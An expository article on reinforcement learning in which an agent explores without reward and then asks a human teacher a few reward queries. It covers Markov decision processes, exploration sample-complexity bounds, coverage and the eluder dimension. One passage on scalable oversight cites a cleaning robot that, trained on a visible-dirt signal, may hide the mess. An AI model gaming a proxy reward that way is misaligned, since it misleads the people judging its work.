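# Reward-free exploration followed by few reward queries in reinforcement learning

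## Background: separating the cost of experience from the cost of reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores each step. In a video game it can be computed automatically, but for a household robot or a medical treatment somebody has to supply it by watching or measuring, which takes time and money.

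One family of methods therefore splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores its environment without any reward and records what happens. It then asks a teacher, usually a person, a small number of questions about the recorded situations and uses the answers to compute a good way of acting. This makes it possible to count the experience and the questions separately. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) proved the central result about such methods, which is that, under certain assumptions, the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is and how reliable the answers are, but not on how much experience the agent needs.

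### The decision process

The usual mathematical model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. It has S states, A actions, a transition model and a reward function, and the agent interacts with it in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At step h the agent observes the state s_h and picks an action a_h. It earns the reward r_h(s_h, a_h), a number between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s_{h+1} with probability P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start.

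Kong and Yang use the example of a robot learning a backflip. The state holds the robot's joint angles, speed, height and rotation since take-off. The action is the forces its motors apply, and an episode is a few seconds of movement. A person gives a reward of 1 for a successful flip and 0 for a failure. The state has to include the rotation because the reward depends only on the current state and action. Without it, a robot that has just landed a flip would be in the same state as one that never left the ground, and any reward function would have to give both the same reward for the same action.

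A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state and step. Its value is the total reward it earns on average over an episode that starts in s_1:

V^π(s_1) = E_π[ r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ].

The optimal policy π* has the highest value, and a policy π is ε-optimal if V^{π*}(s_1) − V^π(s_1) ≤ ε. Suppose the person scores only the last step of each episode. The value of a policy is then its chance of a successful flip. If the optimal policy lands 95 flips in 100 and the learned policy lands 90, the learned policy is 0.05-optimal. Because the data are random, guarantees of ε-optimality in this field hold only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also a small number.

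### Why rewards pile up

In the ordinary setting, the agent receives a reward at each of the H steps in an episode, whether it needs it or not. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the S states and A actions are few enough to list. It shows that finding a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best takes SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can beat that order in the worst case. This comes to SAH⁴/ε² transitions, and as many rewards. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs 200,000 rewards to find a policy whose total is within 1 of the best (out of a possible 10), and 20 million to find one within 0.1.

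A person cannot provide the 20 million rewards that a simulator can easily produce. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. At four seconds per comparison, a million comparisons take about 1,100 hours and a thousand take a little over one. This difference matters because, as Kong and Yang point out, experimental systems run for about a million steps on only a hundred to a thousand queries. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time.

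Reducing the number of reward queries further may save little in some settings. Christiano and colleagues put the human labour for 5,000 answers on an Atari game, given by non-experts, at about $36 and the computing at about $25, and concluded that further reductions were already bringing diminishing returns. The case for fewer queries is much stronger when each one is expensive. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and each observation of it needs an expensive medical test. Methods with mathematical guarantees have generally still needed many queries. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing approaches require a person to give feedback in every round, which is impractical in real applications.

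There is reason to think that most of these rewards are redundant. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier. An agent has to visit every state-action pair that matters many times to learn where it leads, and those visits are enough to learn the reward as well. Their remark assumes that each visit yields a reward without anyone having to supply it. When a human teacher has to supply the reward, the number of visits still depends on the environment, but the teacher may not need to give a reward at every visit.

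### Scalable oversight and early active reward learning

People trained agents with their own judgments well before theorists studied the practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the direct use of human rewards back through methods such as TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In TAMER, a human trainer gives feedback while the agent acts. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues had people rate how well a robot grasped objects and combined this with active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled.

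Safety researchers reached the same problem from a different starting point. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues considered a robot that cleans an office. The right measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but such an inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example. A simpler signal, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, can diverge from what the user cares about, and a robot that learns from it may hide the mess. They called this the problem of scalable oversight and proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for studying it. In this framework, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the steps or episodes but is still evaluated on all of them.

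The simplest approach is to discard the episodes without a reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this generally makes learning very slow. Amodei and colleagues set the challenge of learning almost as fast as if every episode had a reward. They listed several uses for the unlabelled episodes, including improving the agent's model of the transitions. They thought the most interesting version was the active one, in which the agent requests the rewards that would help it most, and they wanted to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low. As a first experiment, they suggested an easy control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

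Kaufmann and colleagues credit the idea of semi-supervised reinforcement learning to a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano and note that the term has since become less common. Some early work used the term for a different setup; *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, provides rewards in some environments and none in others. The later two-phase methods kept the aim of limiting both reward requests and training time.

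### The two-phase protocol

Jin and colleagues gave the exploration phase its standard form. The phase lasts K episodes. Before episode k, the agent uses everything it recorded in the first k − 1 episodes to choose a policy π_k. It then runs π_k for H steps and records the states and actions. Throughout the phase, the agent receives no reward, doesn't query the teacher, and doesn't know what the task will be.

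In the second phase, the agent may no longer act in the environment. In Jin and colleagues' version, it receives a complete reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded data. Since the agent doesn't have to learn the reward function, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) defines a method's sample complexity as the number K of exploration episodes.

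In Kong and Yang's method, the agent has to learn the reward function in the second phase by querying a teacher. It starts that phase with a pool of state-action pairs from the recorded trajectories. It sends selected pairs to the teacher as reward queries, fits a reward function to the answers, and plans a policy with that function and the recorded transitions. It can't return to the environment to collect a more informative pair. (In one version, for large state spaces, the pool combines each recorded state with a randomly chosen action, so the teacher may judge an action that the agent never took there.) There are now two quantities to count: the number of episodes K, all in the first phase, and the number of queries, all in the second. For a new task in the same environment, the agent reuses the recorded trajectories and needs only new queries.

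Christiano and colleagues found that a variant of their system did poorly when it gathered all its queries at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with the learning. This result seems to count against two-phase methods, but it doesn't settle whether they can work. The early clips came from an untrained policy that moved at random, and as the agent improved it reached situations that no answer had covered. A two-phase method avoids this problem only if its exploration has already recorded the situations that a good policy will meet.

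### Neighbouring problems

In work first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger and colleagues study an agent that chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward. Its score is the total reward, seen or unseen, minus what it paid. It can pay to see only the current step's reward, so if it passes through a state without paying, it must return there to learn that reward. Learning about the environment and learning about the task compete for the same steps. Even with one state and several actions, the worst-case loss over n rounds, including payments, grows like n^{2/3}, compared with n^{1/2} when rewards are free to see.

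Yet an early form of the two-phase idea appears in the same work. Krueger and colleagues observe that the agent can learn the transition model without querying any rewards, and that in some situations it does best to learn the model first and then use it to choose better queries. One of their test environments is a long corridor that forks at the end. Every policy goes down the corridor, so knowing the rewards along it cannot change any decision, and only the two states after the fork are worth querying. An agent can't know this until it has learned the layout. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, continued this line of work and said they hoped to reduce human labour.

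Offline reinforcement learning looks more like the second phase. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as learning from a fixed set of trajectories that some unknown policy produced, with no further interaction. The data usually include the rewards, so the learner doesn't need to query them. The learner is also limited to what the unknown policy visited, whereas a two-phase agent chose its own trajectories, so any gaps in its data result from its own exploration.

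*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a harder problem. Every step has a reward, but the agent may be unable to see it, as when a human supervisor leaves the room. For some actions, the agent may never see the reward, and after enough exploration it has to assume the worst about them. In the two-phase protocol, by contrast, the teacher will answer queries about any pair in the pool.

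### The noisy answer

Kong and Yang allow the teacher only two answers, "good" and "bad", and they allow mistakes. Fix a step h and let z = (s, a) be a state-action pair in the pool. The teacher's answer Y is 1 ("good") with probability f*(z) and 0 ("bad") with probability 1 − f*(z). The function f* is the response model, and it determines the true reward:

r(z) = 1 if f*(z) > 1/2, and r(z) = 0 if f*(z) ≤ 1/2.

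The true reward is therefore whatever answer the teacher would give more often than not. This definition allows for slips of attention, but if the teacher is consistently mistaken about some kind of flip, the mistake becomes the true reward and the agent will learn it. The model also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent. A person who remembers their previous answer and repeats it violates this assumption, so it is better to think of the repeated answers as coming from different people, or from one person who has forgotten their earlier answers.

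If f*(z) is very close to 1/2, the teacher answers almost at random, and no reasonable number of answers will reveal the reward. Kong and Yang exclude this case by assuming a margin Δ > 0 with |f*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every pair z. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time on every pair has a margin of 0.3. They argue that a good value of Δ is a constant, because a teacher who answers nearly at random wouldn't be much help. This is a fair point about choosing teachers, but the assumption must also hold for borderline flips, on which even an expert may waver.

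### How many answers one state needs

With a single pair z the whole problem reduces to estimating the bias of a coin. The learner queries z n times and takes the majority answer, with a tie counting as "bad". Suppose the true reward is 1, so that f*(z) > 1/2 + Δ. The majority is wrong only if the average of the n answers is 1/2 or less, which means that it has fallen more than Δ below its expected value f*(z). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this can happen. For n independent answers between 0 and 1, the average falls t or more below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Putting t = Δ gives

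P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2nΔ²),

and the same argument with the signs reversed covers a true reward of 0. To push the right-hand side down to δ the learner needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.605. For a teacher who is right 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3 and Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.605/0.18, or 26 answers after rounding up. For a teacher who is right 55% of the time, the margin is 0.05 and the inequality gives about 920. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that fewer answers suffice, 13 for the 80% teacher and roughly 540 for the 55% teacher. The number of answers needed still scales roughly with 1/Δ², so halving a small margin multiplies it by about four.

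The formula does not depend on ε or K. The reward of z is a single bit, and once the majority of answers gets that bit right, the reward is known exactly, so requiring a better final policy gives no reason to query z again. If the reward were an arbitrary number that the teacher reported with noise, each further digit would take more answers. The number of episodes, K, does not matter because there is only one pair to ask about, however often the agent visited it. A real pool holds up to KH pairs, and if a learner made 26 queries about each of them, the total would again depend on K. Kong and Yang avoid this by using the answers about a few pairs to determine the reward of the others.

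## Exploring without a reward: what the data must cover

A two-phase agent can't go back to the environment once it learns its task, so its recorded trajectories must already contain whatever the task requires. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, a method achieves reward-free exploration if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its data let the agent compute an ε-optimal policy for every reward function simultaneously. The probability is over the randomness of the exploration phase. If exploration succeeds, the data suffice for every reward function, including one designed after searching the data for gaps.

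Acting at random is a poor way to collect such data. Suppose a state lies at the end of a 50-step corridor, and at each step one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other ends the episode. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random reaches that state about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. The agent therefore has to explore deliberately, even without a reward to guide it.

Published rates for this problem are easy to misread because papers use different units and assumptions. The rates below are in episodes, not transitions, and ε refers to the total reward of an episode, which can reach H. They omit constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ except where these matter. Transition probabilities may be stationary, meaning the same at every step of an episode, or they may change from step to step. If they change, there are H times as many to learn, which typically multiplies the required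 number of episodes by H. The upper bounds below allow changing transitions unless the text says otherwise.

### States that the agent can ignore

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. Fortunately, these states also matter little, because no policy can earn much reward in a place that it almost never visits. Jin and colleagues call a state s at step h significant if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least σ, a threshold that the method sets. (They write δ for this threshold, which here already stands for the failure probability.)

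Any policy reaches a given insignificant state at a given step with probability below σ. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, so the chance of meeting an insignificant one during an episode is below SHσ. The agent then loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is below SH²σ. Jin and colleagues set σ = ε/(2SH²), which keeps this loss below ε/2. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the agent can ignore any state that every policy reaches less than once in 20,000 episodes.

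### Learning to reach one state at a time

For the remaining states, the agent picks a state s and a step h, and gives itself a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy under this reward is the probability that it reaches s at step h, so the agent can use an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm to find the policy most likely to do so. Jin and colleagues use EULER, which Zanette and Brunskill introduced in 2019.

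The agent repeats this for all SH combinations and keeps every policy that EULER used along the way. It changes each policy in one respect: on arriving at the target state s at step h, the agent picks its action uniformly at random, so that it tries all of them. It then runs N new episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the whole collection, and records them. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that such an episode contains the pair (s, a) at step h, and let P_h^π(s, a) be the same probability under some other policy π. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every policy π, every action a and every significant s,

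P_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH.

This inequality defines coverage here. The factor 2SAH comes from how the agent collects data. For a given state and step, the agent has probability 1/(SH) of drawing a policy meant for them. These policies reach the state, on average, at least half as often as any policy could, and the agent then picks a given action with probability 1/A. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the factor is 400. If the best policy for some future task visits a state-action pair in one episode out of ten, the recorded data contain that pair in at least one episode out of 4,000.

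### Planning for any reward

The agent estimates each transition probability by counting transitions in the recorded episodes. If it took action a 200 times in state s at step h and arrived in s′ 50 of those times, the estimate is 1/4. It then treats the estimated model as true and computes the best policy for the given reward function.

The estimates for rarely visited pairs are poor, but an error at a pair affects a policy's value only in proportion to how often the policy goes there. Coverage guarantees that the data contain more visits where some policy can go often. Jin and colleagues show that, with enough episodes, the value V̂^π in the estimated model differs from the true value V^π by at most ε for every policy and every reward function together. The rest of the argument takes one line. Write π* for the best policy under the given reward function and π̂ for the one that the agent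 computes. Then

V^{π*} − V^{π̂} = (V^{π*} − V̂^{π*}) + (V̂^{π*} − V̂^{π̂}) + (V̂^{π̂} − V^{π̂}).

The outer brackets are each at most ε, and the middle one is at most 0 because π̂ is the best policy in the estimated model. The learned policy is therefore within 2ε of the best, and halving the model's error reduces this bound to ε.

Exploration takes on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes in total. The first term comes from the recorded episodes. The second comes from the SH searches for ways to reach each state, each of which takes about H⁶S³A/ε episodes. Papers usually quote only the first term because it dominates as ε goes to zero. But with ten states and ten steps, where the total reward can reach 10, the second term is larger until ε falls below 0.0001.

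### Why the number of states enters squared

When the agent can see the reward while it learns, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to S. The extra factor of S in Jin and colleagues' bound is unavoidable in general. They prove that every reward-free method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case, even with stationary transitions.

The construction starts with a single state, from which each action leads to one of 2n end states. The probabilities are all close to 1/(2n), and the agent doesn't know the small deviations. If the rewards of the end states are known in advance, the agent only needs to learn each action's average reward. It can estimate this to within ε with about 1/ε² tries per action, however many end states there are.

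If the reward comes later, it may single out any group of end states, such as those that one action reaches slightly more often than another, so the agent needs to know nearly the whole distribution over end states for each action. After m tries of an action, the agent's estimate of each probability is off by about √(1/(2nm)). Over 2n end states these errors add up to about √(2n/m), which falls to ε only when m is about 2n/ε². The number of tries per action therefore grows with the number of states the action can lead to.

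Jin and colleagues use information theory to show that no method can do better than plain counting. They choose a set of possible distributions whose size is exponential in n, and show that the policies a successful method returns for suitable rewards would identify the true distribution. Identifying it takes on the order of n bits of information, but each try supplies only about ε² bits because the distributions are all nearly uniform.

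The second factor of S comes from placing n copies of this problem at the bottom of a branching tree. A reward function can make any copy the best one to reach, so the agent has to learn all of them. The agent stays in an end state for the rest of the episode and collects its reward about H times. This multiplies the effect of errors in the probabilities by about H, so the agent must estimate them to within ε/H, which contributes the factor H².

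For transitions that change from step to step, the exact power of H remained open until 2026. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) extended the construction by letting the agent wait in the starting state. The distributions at the bottom of the tree differ from step to step, and a reward function can force the agent to leave the starting state at one particular step. The agent must therefore learn roughly H times as many distributions, which raises the lower bound to H³S²A/ε².

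### Using uncertainty as the reward

Running a separate search for every state and step wastes data, because the episodes from one search would also help the others. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced all the searches with one. Their agent keeps an upper bound on the error in its model's estimate of any policy's value under any reward, and goes where that bound is largest. They note that Fiechter proposed a very similar algorithm in 1994 to find the best policy for a single reward.

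The bound works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s at step h n times. Its error about the value of this choice has two parts. It may be wrong about where the action leads, and it may be wrong about what happens after that. This gives

E_h(s, a) = (H − h) √(2β/n) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b),

with E_{H+1} = 0 and every E_h(s, a) capped at H − h, the most that the remaining steps can still pay. The quantity β grows roughly like log(1/δ) + S, and the S is there because the agent must estimate a whole distribution over next states. Neither the reward nor the policy to be evaluated appears in the formula, so the agent can compute E_h(s, a) during exploration. In each episode it takes the actions with the highest E, as if (H − h)√(2β/n) were a reward. Such a term is called an exploration bonus. The agent stops when its bound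 at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. At that point the two outer brackets in the decomposition above add up to at most ε for any reward function.

This takes on the order of H⁴SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² episodes. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) removed another factor of H by using a bonus that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The error of an average of n observations shrinks like 1/√n, so the squared error shrinks like 1/n. The bonus can shrink at this faster rate because the agent in effect adds up squared errors over the episode and takes the square root once at the end.

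A rough calculation shows the saving. Suppose K episodes are spread evenly over the SA pairs at each step, so that each pair is visited n = K/(SA) times, and take β to be about S. In the recursion of Kaufmann and colleagues, each of the H steps can contribute an error of about H√(S/n), for a total of H²√(S/n). Setting this equal to ε gives K = H⁴S²A/ε². This is too pessimistic, because the total reward of an episode never exceeds H, so its variance never exceeds H². Randomness at a single step may change the future reward by about H, but not independently at every step. Ménard and colleagues take this into account, which reduces the total error to about H√(HS/n) and K to H³S²A/ε².

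The variance at each step depends on the reward, which the agent doesn't know yet. Ménard and colleagues therefore bound the sum of the variances by H² for any reward. That leaves a sum of terms β/n, which the agent can reduce by exploring. The new 1/n bonus also makes the agent turn sooner to state-action pairs it knows less well, because the bonus falls by a factor of 100 as visits to a pair rise from 1 to 100, while a 1/√n bonus falls only by a factor of 10.

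Ridel and Cohen's lower bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so we know how the number of episodes needed for reward-free exploration grows when the states and actions are few enough to list. The rate doesn't determine how many episodes an actual agent needs, because the constant in Ménard and colleagues' theorem includes the factor 5587e⁶, which is more than two million.

### When the reward functions are fixed in advance

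A user may not need data that work for every possible reward function. A household robot might have 50 possible tasks, none of them designed to exploit errors in its data. The factor S is then unnecessary. For one reward function that doesn't depend on the data, the agent only has to predict one average per state-action pair accurately, as in the example with known end states. For N such functions, it has to predict N averages per pair accurately at once. This takes only about log N times as many visits, because the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as the data grow. This is consistent with the S² lower bound, which uses a number of reward functions exponential in S, making log N of order S.

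Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) proved an upper bound of this kind in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UCBZero, is a form of Q-learning, which updates a table of estimated values after every step without modeling the transitions. During exploration it sets every reward to zero, so the table contains only exploration bonuses. After about log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes of exploration, it finds ε-optimal policies for N tasks.

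They also changed what the learner receives after exploring. In their task-agnostic setting, the learner gets a noisy sample of each task's reward at every recorded step and must estimate the N reward functions from these samples. The number of episodes needed must therefore grow with log N, without limit. Their lower bound of log(N)H²SA/ε² uses an environment in which the agent already knows the transitions and its actions don't affect them, so the only difficulty is telling good rewards from bad. If the learner gets the exact functions instead, UCBZero can handle any number of them with about H⁶S²A²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues' remark that learning the reward is not the statistical barrier thus holds for one task but fails for a very large number of tasks with noisy rewards.

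Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case in which the reward functions are fixed in advance, at most polynomial in number, and revealed in exact form only after exploration. They call this reward-agnostic exploration, but other authors use the term more loosely. For example, the monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treats "reward-free" and "reward-agnostic" as synonyms. For small enough ε, Li, Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the same order as is needed when the agent sees its reward throughout.

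Their exploration rests on a neat fact about coverage, which Ridel and Cohen present in its simplest form. Suppose that every pair is reachable, and choose the exploration policy that maximises the sum of log μ_h(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm punishes neglect, because it drops steeply as any probability approaches zero. Now mix in a little of some other policy π. The sum changes at the rate

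Σ P_h^π(s, a)/μ_h(s, a) − SAH,

and at the maximum this can't be positive. So the coverage ratios of any policy, added over all pairs and steps, come to at most SAH. Jin and colleagues had bounded each ratio separately by 2SAH, which is a much weaker guarantee.

The agent can't carry out this maximisation directly because it doesn't know how often each policy visits each pair. Li and colleagues estimate these frequencies one step at a time, using what the agent has learned about the transitions up to step h to explore step h + 1. They also add a small constant inside the logarithm so that unreachable pairs don't make the sum minus infinity. After exploration, their planner subtracts a penalty from the value of rarely visited pairs so that the final policy doesn't rely on them.

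The estimation requires a lot of data. According to Ridel and Cohen, it adds a term of order H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which exceeds the main term unless ε is tiny. They reduced this term to H⁴S²A/ε. Their agent explores in a single run and gives itself a reward of 1/(c + n) for a pair it has visited n times, where c is a constant. The slope of log n is 1/n, so pursuing this reward moves the agent towards the same maximum. The agent can also reuse its data throughout the run instead of starting again for each new policy.

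The table compares the upper bounds for changing transitions. The last column sets S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithms, so its figures are useful only relative to each other.

| Method | Reward functions | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 2 × 10¹² |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | any | H⁴S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Ménard and colleagues | any | H³S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ |
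| Zhang and colleagues | N, fixed in advance | log(N)H⁵SA/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ × log N |
| Li and colleagues | polynomially many, fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² + H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Ridel and Cohen | polynomially many, fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 2.2 × 10⁷ |

In this example, fixing the reward functions in advance saves nothing, because Ridel and Cohen's bound is slightly higher than the one Ménard and colleagues proved for all reward functions. It does help at higher accuracy. With ε = 0.01, Ridel and Cohen's bound is 4 × 10⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁹ for all reward functions. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that their bound is still above the best known lower bound when ε is large.

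### Large state spaces

All these rates depend on S, which makes them useless for a robot whose joint angles and speeds can take too many values to list. For such a robot, the agent has to draw conclusions about states it has never visited, which requires an assumption about how states resemble each other.

In a linear MDP, a known function φ describes each state-action pair by d numbers, its features. The probability of moving from (s, a) to s′ is the inner product of φ(s, a) with an unknown vector that depends on s′. Pairs with similar features therefore have similar distributions over next states, so the data must cover the directions in feature space rather than every pair. If Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs visited so far, the usual measure of uncertainty about a pair is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is large when its features point in a direction that the data cover poorly. If every pair has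 a feature of its own, this reduces to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the pair.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an algorithm for when the reward is also linear in the features. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. In a tabular environment, the number of features d equals SA, which makes this bound worse than the H⁵S²A/ε² of Jin and colleagues. The bound is better only when a few features describe many states.

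The same work shows that reward-free exploration needs exponentially many episodes in the worst case if only the optimal Q-function, rather than the transitions, is assumed to be linear. The optimal Q-function is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. One explanation for the result is that this function depends on the reward, so the agent can make little use of its linearity while the reward is hidden, whereas linear transitions let it generalise from the first episode.

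Wagenmaker and colleagues found in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) that hiding the reward does not make linear MDPs harder in the worst case. This is compatible with the extra factor of S in small environments because the two results compare different worst cases. Linear MDPs with d features include many environments besides those with SA = d separate state-action pairs, and learning in some of these may be as hard as reward-free exploration even when the agent sees its reward.

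### The reward still has to come from somewhere

Nearly all of this work counts episodes and assumes that rewards are available without limit once exploration ends. Even UCBZero, which doesn't receive the reward function, requires a reward sample for every recorded step of each task. Theoretical work on learning from recorded data often makes similar assumptions. In their chapter on offline reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the exact reward functions, and say that unknown rewards would add only moderate technical difficulty.

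That is a reasonable view if each recorded step comes with its reward. If a human teacher has to supply the rewards, the 2 × 10⁷ episodes in the third row of the table contain 2 × 10⁸ steps to judge, which would take about 25 years without a break at four seconds each. In that small example the teacher could skip repeats, since ten states, two actions and ten steps allow only 200 different cases. In a large state space almost every recorded state-action pair is new, and good coverage alone does not limit how many the teacher must judge.

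## Choosing which recorded states to label

The teacher can judge fewer pairs if the answers about some of them determine the reward of others. If backflips with 350 and 370 degrees of rotation are both good, the learner doesn't need to ask about 360 degrees, as long as the reward can't turn bad and then good again in between. The questions it can skip therefore depend on which response models it considers possible, a set called the reward class F. Kong and Yang assume that F contains the true response model f*, and they bound the number of queries using the eluder dimension and covering number of F.

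The method learns the reward of each time step separately. Below, h is a fixed step, and the pool is the K state-action pairs the agent recorded at that step, one per episode.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the first of these measures in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013). They describe a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but each time has to tell them something that doesn't follow from what she said before. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

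For a list of pairs Z, let

‖f − f′‖_Z = √( Σ_{z in Z} (f(z) − f′(z))² )

be the total disagreement between two functions on the list. A further pair z is α-dependent on Z if any two functions in F with ‖f − f′‖_Z ≤ α also satisfy |f(z) − f′(z)| ≤ α. Otherwise z is α-independent of Z, which means that two candidates can look almost the same on the whole list and still differ by more than α at z. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, α) is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for some α′ ≥ α, every pair is α′-independent of the pairs before it. (The scale α is unrelated to the accuracy ε of the final policy.)

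The simplest class is a lookup table, which contains every assignment of probabilities to m pairs. Two tables can agree on all the earlier pairs and differ by 1 at the next one, so a sequence can run through all m pairs. It must stop there because every pair is α-dependent on itself. The eluder dimension is therefore m for any α below 1. An answer about one pair gives no information about the others, so the teacher has to judge all m. Osband and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* that the eluder dimension of any class is at most the number of distinct inputs.

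In the linear model, f(z) = (⟨φ(z), w⟩ + 1)/2, where φ(z) is a vector of d known features and w is a vector of d unknown weights. If the learner could observe f without noise, d pairs with linearly independent features would determine w, and therefore f at every other pair. When α is above zero, the sequence of pairs can be somewhat longer, because small disagreements at earlier pairs can combine into a large one at the next.

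Russo and Van Roy's companion paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), shows that the extra length is at most a logarithmic factor. Let V be the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. If the next pair is α-independent of the earlier ones, then φᵀV⁻¹φ is at least 1/2, and adding the pair multiplies the determinant of V by at least 3/2. The determinant thus grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the bounded size of the features keeps it below a polynomial of degree d in that length. The length is therefore at most of order d log(1/α).

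The explicit version of this bound is loose. With two features, weights between −1 and 1, and α = 0.15, it is about 54, but if the pool contains only the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eluder dimension is 2 because there are only two distinct inputs. For rewards that depend on products of p features, Osband and Van Roy give a bound of order p², again up to logarithmic factors.

### Logistic models and harder classes

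The logistic model passes the same weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, f(z) = e^u/(1 + e^u) with u = ⟨φ(z), w⟩. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Where it is flat, quite different weight vectors give almost the same probabilities, so answers from there give little information about the steep part. The bound in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* accounts for this through r, the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest, and has order r²d log(r/α).

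If u stays between −S and S, then r = cosh²(S/2). For S = 2, the teacher's probability of saying "good" ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, and r² is about 5.7. For S = 5, it ranges from 0.007 to 0.993, and r² is about 1,400. This bound therefore gets much worse when it has to allow for an almost infallible teacher, even though such a teacher needs to judge each pair fewer times. Kong and Yang give the order as d for logistic models too, but this is correct only if S is fixed.

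Some growth with S is unavoidable. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that, for logistic models, a closely related version of the dimension can grow exponentially with the smaller of S and d − 1. However, the exponent in their lower bound contains the factor 1/4,300, so the bound is weak for weights of ordinary size.

The bound fails if the curve is completely flat somewhere. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows this for the ReLU function, a standard component of neural networks that is zero for negative inputs. The eluder dimension can then be exponential in the number of features. A ReLU unit can be positive in one small region and zero everywhere else, and a space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many such regions. An answer of zero in one region leaves almost all the others possible. The paper also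 identifies classes that have a small eluder dimension but need exponentially many features to be written as linear or logistic models, so the measure covers more than those two families.

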